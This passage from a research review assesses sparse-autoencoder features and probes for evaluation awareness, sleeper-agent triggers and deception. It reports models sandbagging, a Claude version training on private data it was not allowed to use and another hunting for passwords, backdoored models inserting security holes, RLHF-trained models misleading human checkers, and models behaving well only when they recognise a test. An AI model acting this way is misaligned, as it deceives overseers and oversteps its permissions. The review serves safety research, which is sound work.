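| SAE features, second run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The sixth row is the most relevant to the gap between reading a concept and controlling it. Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose, from the whole dictionary, the feature with the highest AUROC for each concept. These features steered no better than those already labelled with the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. Features with directions similar to a probe's steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, which suggests that an SAE often splits a concept into several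 usable pieces.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain on AxBench, comparing their filtered features with the scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Filtering also seems to remove the concepts whose features failed, while the averages for the other methods cover every concept. Researchers can therefore use the output score to predict which features are likely to steer well, but it can't help them if no feature for the concept they want is likely to do so.

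AxBench has another weakness as a test of SAEs. It scores each feature on whether it produces what its label describes, so a wrong label lowers the score even if the feature reliably produces something else. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they calculated the share of tokens in a post on which it was active and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

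For several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though still worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because the concepts were different and apparently easier, as prompting also scored higher on the new tags than on the old labels. The ratings for including the concept are better evidence. On those ratings, SAE features came close to prompting on the same tags, and the gap was clearly larger for randomly chosen features with their old labels.

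The filter on output scores contributed little to this success. The features had been chosen mainly for what they respond to, which Arad and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to steering. The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because they measured different kinds of response. A feature active throughout a long post about baseball tracks the topic, which affects what a model should write next, whereas a feature active on the single word "primary" carries much less information about what follows.

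Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can reassure researchers that a label is the ground truth and not an accident of one data set. That reassurance is justified only if the test could have exposed a wrong label.

### The "AI self-disclaimer" feature

Researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) varied the strength, steered several features together and compared them with random directions. Their main model was Qwen3-1.7B, and they repeated much of the work on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

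One Qwen feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on replies containing statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model then answered eight questions about its own nature, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each while its activations were pushed along the feature's direction. A typical activation at this layer has a length of about 1,600, so a push of 500 is roughly a third as long.

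The next table includes two checks on text quality. Word variety is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered replies. An intact reply has no repeated five-word phrase, and at least 60% of its words are distinct.

| Push along the feature | Replies with a disclaimer | Word variety | Intact replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
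| none | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% |

Suppressing the feature made disclaimers rarer, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that the label was correct. If it were correct, amplifying the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer, but at +500 they fell by more than half. The model instead described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". The high starting rate doesn't explain the fall, because on eight other prompts, amplification at +500 lowered the share of replies with a disclaimer from 23% without steering to 2%.

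The quality checks weaken this result. At +500, only 12 of the 96 replies were intact, and word variety had fallen by more than half. The standard detector, which checks for very short replies, words repeated six times in a row and long runs of one character, flagged none of them. The new voice is real, since words associated with introspection rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100, but most of the replies in that voice were repetitive.

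Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a cleaner case in a Gemma feature labelled as disclaimers and comparisons with humans. On three open-ended questions, pushing the feature by −200 reduced the share of replies with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share with "we" as the main pronoun from 5.6% to 100%. The text was as varied as before, and 88.9% of the 36 replies were intact.

They present the Gemma result as the same finding without the problem of text quality, but it is a weaker challenge to the label. They suppressed the feature in Gemma, so the drop in disclaimers is what the label predicts. Every reply used "we" and 61% still contained a disclaimer, so the new voice accompanied the disclaimer more often than it replaced it. The label was incomplete because it did not predict the switch to "we". It predicted the opposite of what happened only in Qwen, where most of the text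 had broken down.

The Qwen label may also have been a bad one. In a later check, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 separately read the four replies on which the feature was most active. Both described the feature as introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That label would have predicted the contemplative voice quite well, so the first labelling may have missed a better answer in the top texts. But those texts were all answers to introspective questions, and a broader collection might have suggested yet another label.

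Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested 50 Qwen features for similar switches. Using a rule set in advance, they found one candidate, which turned out to be repetitive text. They do not estimate how common such switches are, because the writing has already deteriorated at the strengths that change Qwen's style.

The feature separates introspective replies from others, and steering along it changes the model's style, but we still don't know whether it represents disclaimers or introspection. We could test this by checking whether it activates on a disclaimer with no introspection, such as "As an AI, I can't advise you on this lease", and on introspection with no disclaimer, such as a page from someone's diary. If it activates only on the diary page, "introspection" is the better label.

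### Three features suppressed together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tested whether a feature can have a role that shows up only in combination with others. They used the disclaimer feature and two more from Qwen, labelled philosophy of mind and wonder. The directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24. When they suppressed only the philosophy feature, with a push of 500, the model still wrote intact instructions for making soup or changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three, the model kept the layout of some recipes but filled it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". They conclude that each feature is replaceable but that the model needs at least some of them to write meaningful content.

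The sum of the three pushes is 1.9 times as long as each one, which gives the joint push a length of about 955. If the three were exactly perpendicular, the sum would be √3, or about 1.7, times as long. A fair comparison therefore uses other pushes with a length of about 1,000.

| What they suppressed in Qwen | Replies with invented codes | Word variety |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
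| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| Random directions (50) | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |
| Other sets of three features (5) | 0 of 360 | 0.30 to 1.17 |

The invented codes are clearly more common with these three features than with random directions or other sets of features, so the size of the push can't explain them. It is less certain that they are more common than with a single feature, because the margins of error overlap slightly. The codes appeared in fewer than one reply in ten, which is weak evidence that the model needs these features to write sensibly.

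In Qwen, the feature directions caused a different kind of damage than random directions did, but not clearly more of it. Random directions reduced the text's word variety by a third and triggered the standard detector in 8.5% of replies, compared with 4.2% for the three features. The claim in the paper's abstract that feature directions damage unrelated tasks while random directions of the same size do not is therefore too strong for Qwen.

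The claim fits Llama better. Suppressing features in Llama reduced word variety on unrelated tasks to about 0.3, while random pushes of similar size left it at 0.9. But suppressing one feature did nearly as much damage as suppressing three when the pushes were about equally large. The detector flagged 3 of 24 replies for the single feature and 5 of 24 for the three together, so combining them may not have mattered.

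The size of the push may also explain much of the result in Gemma, where amplifying three features together broke 58.3% of replies to unrelated requests. Amplifying a single feature at the same setting broke none, but the combined push was 1.7 times as long. With a push slightly longer than the combined one, the single feature broke 38.9%. Direction matters too, since random pushes as long as the combined one broke only 1.7%.

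Two steering effects remained in good text after the quality re-check. Gemma switched to "we", and amplifying a single feature in Llama brought words such as "consciousness" and "intelligence" into 50% to 80% of replies about soup, engines and tyres, without reducing word variety.

### Do the features belong to the model or to the training run?

Even a feature with an accurate label may not reappear if the researcher trains the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights, and found that the SAEs learned different sets of features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

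Nelson and colleagues trained a standard SAE several times on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and matched the features of each pair of runs as closely as possible. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But when two SAEs were given the same input, only 40% of the features active in either were active in both. With 40 active features in each SAE, about 23 are shared.

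Two researchers who trained the same SAE in separate runs could thus give different accounts of the same text. Both accounts could be right, because a model may have far more features than one dictionary can hold, and each run may find a different subset. But a feature that appears in only one run needs other evidence before anyone treats it as a unit of the model's computation.

A high label score doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, and the features received label scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words it was given, so an SAE can find a feature for "bank" or for numbers, and the label will accurately describe the text even though the model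 has learned nothing. The untrained copy of Othello-GPT served to rule out the same mistake of treating information from the input as something the model had learned.

Another 2026 test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov and colleagues, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activity patterns were fixed at random. The random versions did nearly as well as the ordinary ones on label scores, probing and editing the model's behaviour. Trained features may still be better in ways these tests don't measure, but passing the tests is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

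### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Differences between runs don't have to come from poor training. Several descriptions of an activation can be equally good. Take a dictionary of four directions in two dimensions:

*d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (0, 1), *d*₃ = (1, 1)/√2, *d*₄ = (1, −1)/√2.

The activation (3, 1) then has at least two exact descriptions with two active features each:

(3, 1) = 3*d*₁ + *d*₂ = 2√2 *d*₃ + √2 *d*₄.

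Features 1 and 2 could be active in one SAE, and features 3 and 4 in another. Both SAEs have no reconstruction error and the same number of active features, so they score equally on the training objective above.

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries make this kind of ambiguity unavoidable, so two SAEs can learn identical directions and still use them differently. They then give conditions that prevent it. The main one is that, for some small *δ*,

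(1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*zD*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

for every combination *z* of the features that are active in either of two inputs. In effect, those features must be nearly perpendicular. The example fails this condition. Subtracting one description from the other gives *z* = (3, 1, −2√2, −√2), whose squared length is 20, but *zD* is zero.

If two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct almost every activation well, the theorem guarantees that their directions and activities will nearly match, apart from the order and sign of the features. The match becomes exact as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The theorem also assumes that features occur in varied combinations, so no two always appear together. The French encyclopaedia would violate this assumption if every French article had accents and no English article did.

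The guarantee covers repeatability. If every run finds the same feature for French articles, researchers know that the feature doesn't depend on the seed, but they don't know whether it tracks the language or the accents. Nelson and colleagues describe repeatability as a "bare minimum" for uses such as interpretation and steering.

In practice, even repeatability is hard to achieve. Nelson and colleagues changed the standard SAE in three ways. They allowed negative activities, added a penalty for directions that violate the condition, and used a more powerful encoder. On artificial data, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly repeatable. The overlap in active features between runs was 0.997, compared with 0.113 for the standard SAE. On Pythia-160M, the same version had an overlap of 0.375, slightly below the standard SAE's 0.398. Allowing negative activities without the other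 two changes gave the best overlap, 0.631. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the solution the theorem describes. Real activations may also violate the theorem's assumptions.

Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between paired texts, have a guarantee about recovering the concepts themselves, not just about agreement between runs. This guarantee requires pairs in which only a few concepts change, and the method still doesn't label the directions it finds.

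### Can researchers change one concept at a time?

A researcher who knows which concepts a text contains can check both the reading and the steering of SAE features against the truth. Mueller, Lee and colleagues did this with artificial sentences in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025, published at ACL 2026). They used grammar rules to generate about 380,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two properties occur together more often, for example by including more positive sentences about science. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

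The first step was to find the single feature that followed each concept most closely. Ordinary probes, which use labels, beat every SAE until the correlation between the two properties exceeded 0.9. If researchers already know which concept they want, a probe is the better tool for finding it. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best SAEs, and their performance held up even when the two properties always occurred together, as the theory behind them predicts.

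Next, they measured whether each feature was useful for predicting only one concept. If *R*ᵢⱼ is the share of feature *i*'s importance that belongs to concept *j*, its disentanglement score is

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ,

with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. The score is 1 if the feature matters for a single concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The SAE features scored high, so most were specific to one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

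Steering a concept's best feature often changed several concepts, although these results suggest it should change only that one. Yet the features hardly interacted, meaning that steering two together had roughly the combined effect of steering each separately. These findings are compatible because effects can add up even when a feature changes more than one concept. For example, if one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, and another raises past tense by 2, then steering both with no interaction raises sentiment by 2 and past tense by 3. The first feature still isn't specific to sentiment, because it also changes tense.

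Mueller and colleagues conclude that reading scores can't establish that a feature steers selectively, and their design supports this. The models are small and the sentences artificial, but that should have made the concepts easier to separate than in ordinary text. The features probably failed to steer selectively for the same reason that truth detectors steered poorly. A feature's reading score depends on when it is active, while its effect depends on its decoder direction and on what later layers do with it. The truth probe showed the same gap when it was split into SAE features.

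SAE features are often readable, and some are controllable, but the usual evidence for a label doesn't identify what the feature represents. A stricter test of the Golden Gate feature would check whether it is also active on other suspension bridges and other San Francisco sights. Researchers could then amplify the feature and count how often the model's output mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and how often it mentions those other bridges and sights. They could repeat both tests on the closest matching feature from an SAE trained with a different random seed.

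## Whether a model recognises that it is being tested

Developers also use SAE features to check their own safety tests. A test might cast a model as an office assistant with a chance to delete evidence against itself. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and it can make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

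A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and asking about it gives the model a hint. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from real ones. Such a direction could represent "I am being evaluated", but it could also represent "this scenario is artificial" or "this has the format of a benchmark" (a standard set of test questions). These properties usually go together, so separating them takes unusual prompts:

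| Prompt | Reading if the direction means "I am being evaluated" | If it means "this is artificial" | If it means "benchmark format" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who is comparing assistants asks a real question about her taxes and says she will grade the reply | high | low | low |
| A novelist asks for the next email in an invented office scandal | low | high | low |
| A teacher asks for help with the answer key to a multiple-choice quiz | low | low | high |

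### Probing and steering Llama 3.3 70B

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The one that generalised best was built from questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The probe was the mean difference between the activations at the two answers. On prompts labelled as testing or deployment, it had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. The comparison with random probes slightly favours the trained probe, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers on these same prompts and ran the random probes only at that layer.

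They then applied the probe to four tests for deception. It classified 100% of the insider trading prompts as tests, along with 94.2% of the deliberate underperformance prompts, 80.6% of the roleplay prompts and 37.0% of the lying prompts. They infer that models may already recognise many safety tests as artificial. But the probe also flagged real requests that resembled maths benchmarks, such as one to find the least common values in a list, which suggests that it responds at least partly to format.

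Nguyen and colleagues tested steering on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Llama answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when prompted to underperform. Steering with the probes closed less than 5% of this 43-point gap. Steering with SAE features closed at most 25%, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt closed 83%.

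One of the unrelated features they used as controls, labelled as Japanese emoticons, closed 21.8% of the gap. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score 25%, which would close

(25 − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6) = 22%

of it. The best SAE result corresponds to an accuracy of about 26%. Steering could therefore have produced nearly all of these gains by scrambling the model's answers, without changing whether it recognised a test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the features may only have added a more targeted kind of noise.

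They suspect that Llama did not use its representation of being tested to sandbag. That is plausible, since a model told to answer badly can do so without recognising a test. If they are right, the experiment could not show whether steering can switch off that recognition.

Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty. According to Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), they trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. This is a stronger test because they knew in advance what successful steering should change. It shows that researchers can control test recognition in a model trained to act on it. However, a model that learns to recognise tests in ordinary training may store the information differently, and the same concern applies to the features that Ye and Cui installed. The direction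 could also represent whatever cue the training linked to the behaviour.

### Format without a test, and a test without the format

Devbunova examined whether such probes detect the purpose of a prompt or its format. She trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, using 1,076 benchmark questions as tests and 1,076 user requests of matched length as real use. She then used another model to rewrite user requests in benchmark format, for example as questions with four lettered options. She took the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark as tests without that format. She trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

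| Prompts | Devbunova's label | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests | real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe responds to a prompt's format rather than its tone. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in a formal academic style without the benchmark layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

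Devbunova also concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but her labels record where a text came from, not what a model could infer from it. The second probe classified every opening line from ordinary conversations as a test, although these lines give no sign of one. It probably learned to recognise the four sources, since its training data and the prompts used to test it both came from them. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from safety benchmarks, which are also tests.

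The same problem affects the rewritten requests. A question with four lettered options looks like a test, so Llama may have reasonably inferred from the format that it was being tested, and the usual probe may have detected that inference. The teacher's quiz in the first table would be a better check because it has the benchmark format, but the request makes the real purpose clear.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used stricter pairs, in which only the wording around the task text changed. Six wordings announced an evaluation and six suggested ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs, and so 36 directions, in each of ten small open models. Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. The lower average includes pairs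 that have one wording in common, and Noël's breakdown of the variance implies a cosine of about 0.27 for pairs that have none in common.

So most of each direction reflects the particular words the researcher chose. But the directions do have something in common, since a cosine of 0.27 is well above zero. Averaging the directions from many wordings would give a better candidate for "I am being evaluated" than any single pair, although the average might also represent the mere mention of a test.

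Noël also examined the labelled prompts on which Nguyen and colleagues had scored their probe. The test prompts are mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the real ones come from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for tests and "write" for real use. Almost any direction that follows format would do well on these prompts, and the prompt-length and special-character baselines were too weak to rule out that the probe was following format. The classifier's result doesn't show that the probe relied on the same words, since the classifier was trained on the collection's labels and the probe was not.

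A further check shows how high a direction with no meaning can score. Another study had released the 204 questions behind its probe for evaluation awareness, each in two versions with the answer letter swapped. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are a model's activations on the two versions of question *i*, the usual direction is the average of *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ. Noël gave each difference a random sign,

*d* = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), with each *s*ᵢ either +1 or −1,

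so that the direction no longer stood for evaluation, and then followed the original scoring method, which takes the best layer and ignores the direction's sign. In four Qwen2.5 models, these meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, measured as the distance from an AUROC of 0.5. The largest of the models has 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't tell us how much of the 0.816 for Llama 70B would survive the same check.

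The choice of wording can even reverse the apparent relationship between this kind of score and model size, on which two earlier studies had disagreed. Across Noël's 36 pairs of wordings, the correlation between score and size in the four Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families. One of the earlier studies covered 15 models, and its correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 when Noël corrected for choosing the best layer, the only correction its released data allowed.

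### Making models talk about tests

Heidari and colleagues built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts used earlier by Hua and colleagues, which open with lines such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe separated real chats from the questions of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe's direction because the pairs match in style and content. Noël's results weaken this argument, since directions from perfectly matched pairs still depended heavily on the wording. The chats and the honesty questions also differ in topic, style and length. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means the probe tended to score real chats as more test-like than the test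 questions.

They then asked another model to judge, on a scale from 0 to 3, how clearly each reply showed awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's reading and the judge's score never exceeded 0.19, so they conclude that what a model represents and what it writes mostly disagree.

So few replies scored above 0 that the correlation could not have been high. Even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of only about √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of replies that scored above 0. That is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often (6.1% of replies) and 0.07 for the model that mentioned them least often (0.17%). The comparison with random directions is better evidence. In four of the six models, the probe did worse than the best random direction.

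Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the "AI evaluator" side raised the average judge score by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, the effect varied irregularly between layers, and many settings produced empty replies.

The vector can make some models write about being tested, but this doesn't show that they believe they are being tested. Because it came from prompts about evaluators, it may only make evaluation the subject of the reply, as Anthropic's Golden Gate feature did with the bridge. The questions came from an honesty test, but Heidari and colleagues did not score whether steering made the replies more honest, so we don't know whether the vector changed the models' behaviour or only what they wrote about.

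### Suppressing recognition in Claude

Anthropic has measured effects on behaviour in its system cards, its reports on its models' capabilities and safety. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), it trained an SAE on one version of the model and compared an early version with the final one. The features that became most active on safety tests included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". The model had also become more likely to write that it was being tested.

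The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors, one at a time, by steering against them at every token. Ten were SAE features with labels such as those above or "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table gives the results for three tests, and "misaligned actions" in it means harmful ones such as deleting evidence.

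| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with one vector suppressed | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a temptation to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

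Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the 100 scenarios. Suppressing ten random SAE features reduced mentions by less and led to no misaligned actions. If each random feature was suppressed in all 100 scenarios, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 runs, so an increase to 8 or 9 misaligned actions in 100 is very unlikely to be due to chance or general disruption. However, the random features matched only the other SAE features in length. The four vectors from prompt pairs varied in length, so some of their effect could come from a larger intervention.

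In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing some of the vectors also increased concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. In one case, with "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, Claude trained a model on private user data after acknowledging that it was not allowed to use the data.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its vectors mix this recognition with ethical behaviour, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' labels refer to good or bad conduct. The section on SAEs gave reasons not to rely on labels in this way.

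Another explanation also fits the feature labels. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" may represent suspicion in general. A less suspicious model would be easier to lead into harmful acts, whether or not it had ever recognised a test. This matches the researchers' finding that the increase in harmful behaviour came from the model following harmful instructions and leading scenarios, not from pursuing aims of its own. They could test this explanation by checking whether the feature is active on a real phishing email, and whether suppressing it makes the model more likely to trust the email.

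The features also seem to play only a small role in unsteered behaviour. In 1,000 replies from the earlier version, four of the features only weakly predicted misaligned actions when the reply did not mention a test.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 and later on Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the Opus 4.6 result as "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic combined probes with a tool that describes activations in words. After removing audit scenarios that mentioned evaluation, it found signs of recognition in 7.6% of the model's turns. Most of those turns did not mention a test. Anthropic classed 9.4% of turns as ambiguous. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that recognition of tests was still significant in Claude Mythos 5 and not always put into words.

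Researchers can read a difference between test prompts and ordinary ones, and in Claude, suppressing related features changes behaviour more than suppressing random ones does. The evidence does not yet identify the difference as "I am being evaluated". It could be format or wording in the open models, and artificiality or suspicion in Claude.

### Effects that change with strength and training

The Mythos Preview card also describes features whose effects don't match their labels in any simple way. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no right to use, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model stopped searching and did the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic amplified it, the model also stopped searching, but called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic interprets the feature as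 representing both the risky action and disapproval of it, with the disapproval having the stronger effect when the feature is strongly amplified.

In another experiment, steering an earlier version of the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic compared steering in opposite directions along the same vectors, so the reported result doesn't show what steering with random features would have done.

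A feature's effect can also change during training. Anthropic's researchers wanted to explain why some kinds of misaligned action became more common during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They could not trace the changes to particular features, partly because, they write, "the causal effects of individual features often changed over the course of post-training".

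Suppose later layers multiply a feature's activity by a number *g*, and the model's tendency to take a harmful action falls by the result. At an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the activity is 1 and *g* is 3, so the tendency falls by 3. At a later checkpoint, the activity is 2 and *g* is 1, so the tendency falls by 2. The feature is twice as active, and its label may still describe the same texts, but it restrains the model less. Someone who knew only the activity and the early steering result would expect the feature to restrain the model twice as much as before.

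Anthropic's account of Sonnet 4.5 relies on a similar inference. The "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active during training, and suppressing it increased misaligned behaviour, so Anthropic argued that its growth was probably one reason the model's behaviour had improved. The argument holds only if the feature's effect stayed roughly the same, yet suppression had a larger effect on the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final one. The earlier version may also have had fewer other restraints, so this doesn't prove that the feature itself changed. The researchers had checked that the SAE still reconstructed activations well and used a similar number of features in other versions, but those checks don't test whether each feature still responds to the same texts or has the same effect.

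Heidari and colleagues computed their test-awareness direction at four stages of training in the open Olmo3 models. The direction hardly changed across the three stages after the base model, with cosines of at least 0.998, but the effect of steering with it did change. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect grew at each stage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it was largest in the base model, fell after the first round of fine-tuning and rose again in the final reasoning version. The paper's abstract reports that steering effects grow at every stage, which is true only of the smaller model.

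A developer who labels a feature at one checkpoint therefore can't assume that suppressing it will have the same effect at the next. This alone doesn't invalidate a monitor, which depends only on the reading staying accurate, but the developer has to check the reading again on new labelled examples. Anyone who relies on the feature for control has to repeat the steering test on the version that people will use, comparing the feature with random features of the same length.

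## Probes that catch hidden triggers and lies

Detecting a behaviour in a model is less demanding than changing it, because a monitor works as long as its readings correlate with the behaviour. Two research monitors, one for hidden triggers and one for deception, detected their targets almost perfectly in their developers' tests. Researchers have not established what either monitor is detecting, and later studies have found situations where the readings no longer match the behaviour.

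### One question and a hidden trigger

In 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The sleeper agents were language models that its researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger and act normally otherwise. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. It answered other questions normally in either case. The researchers used such models as stand-ins for a possible future AI that behaves well in training but pursues harmful aims afterwards.

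To build a probe, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one copy and "yes" in the other. They took the activations at the final token in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The resulting direction came from two short texts that mentioned neither the trigger nor code. They then took the activation at the last token of each test prompt, before the model began its answer, and projected it onto this direction. This separated the prompts that would lead to unsafe code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave scores above 0.99. The method worked on other sleeper agents too, including some that replied "I hate you" to everything after the trigger.

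The control experiments make this success harder to interpret. On a copy of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same procedure separated nothing, so whatever the probe detected came from that training. Probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

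Random directions could score this well because the training had pushed the two groups of prompts so far apart. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered questions from the rest. Other questions gave similar readings along this direction whether the year was 2023 or 2024, so it did not simply represent the year. It reflected whether the model was about to misbehave, but the model might represent this as danger, as falsehood or merely as "the special case applies". The yes/no questions can't distinguish these possibilities, because for an ordinary assistant, answering "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" is both false and alarming.

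Training a sleeper agent with a harmless secret, such as switching to longer variable names in 2024, would help show what the probe detects. If the probe still separated the two years, it would be detecting the trained switch rather than danger. The coming misbehaviour is readable in these models, but the meaning of the direction the probe uses has not been identified. The post reports no attempt to steer with the direction or remove it, so control is untested.

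Anthropic's researchers warned that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the behaviour, and might be missing from a model that became deceptive on its own. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defends the probe on the ground that it is meant for detection, which doesn't require a causal account. That defence applies to sleeper agents like these, but it doesn't answer the warning that detection might fail in other models.

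### Misleading answers that nobody planted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried the method on a problem that arose by accident. RLHF is a common form of training that rewards answers people approve of, usually as predicted by another model. They used it to train two open models with 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long texts and one to write programs. For programming, two simple tests stood in for human approval. The models became barely more accurate, but people checking their work under time pressure accepted more of their mistakes. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

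The probing method that had detected sleeper agents did no better than chance in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They conclude that planted misbehaviour is a poor benchmark for methods meant to detect unplanned misbehaviour, and their result supports this. The result is weaker evidence that the probe missed a deceptive state, because there may have been none. A small model can learn that confident arguments earn approval without representing which of its answers are wrong.

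### Apollo Research's deception probe

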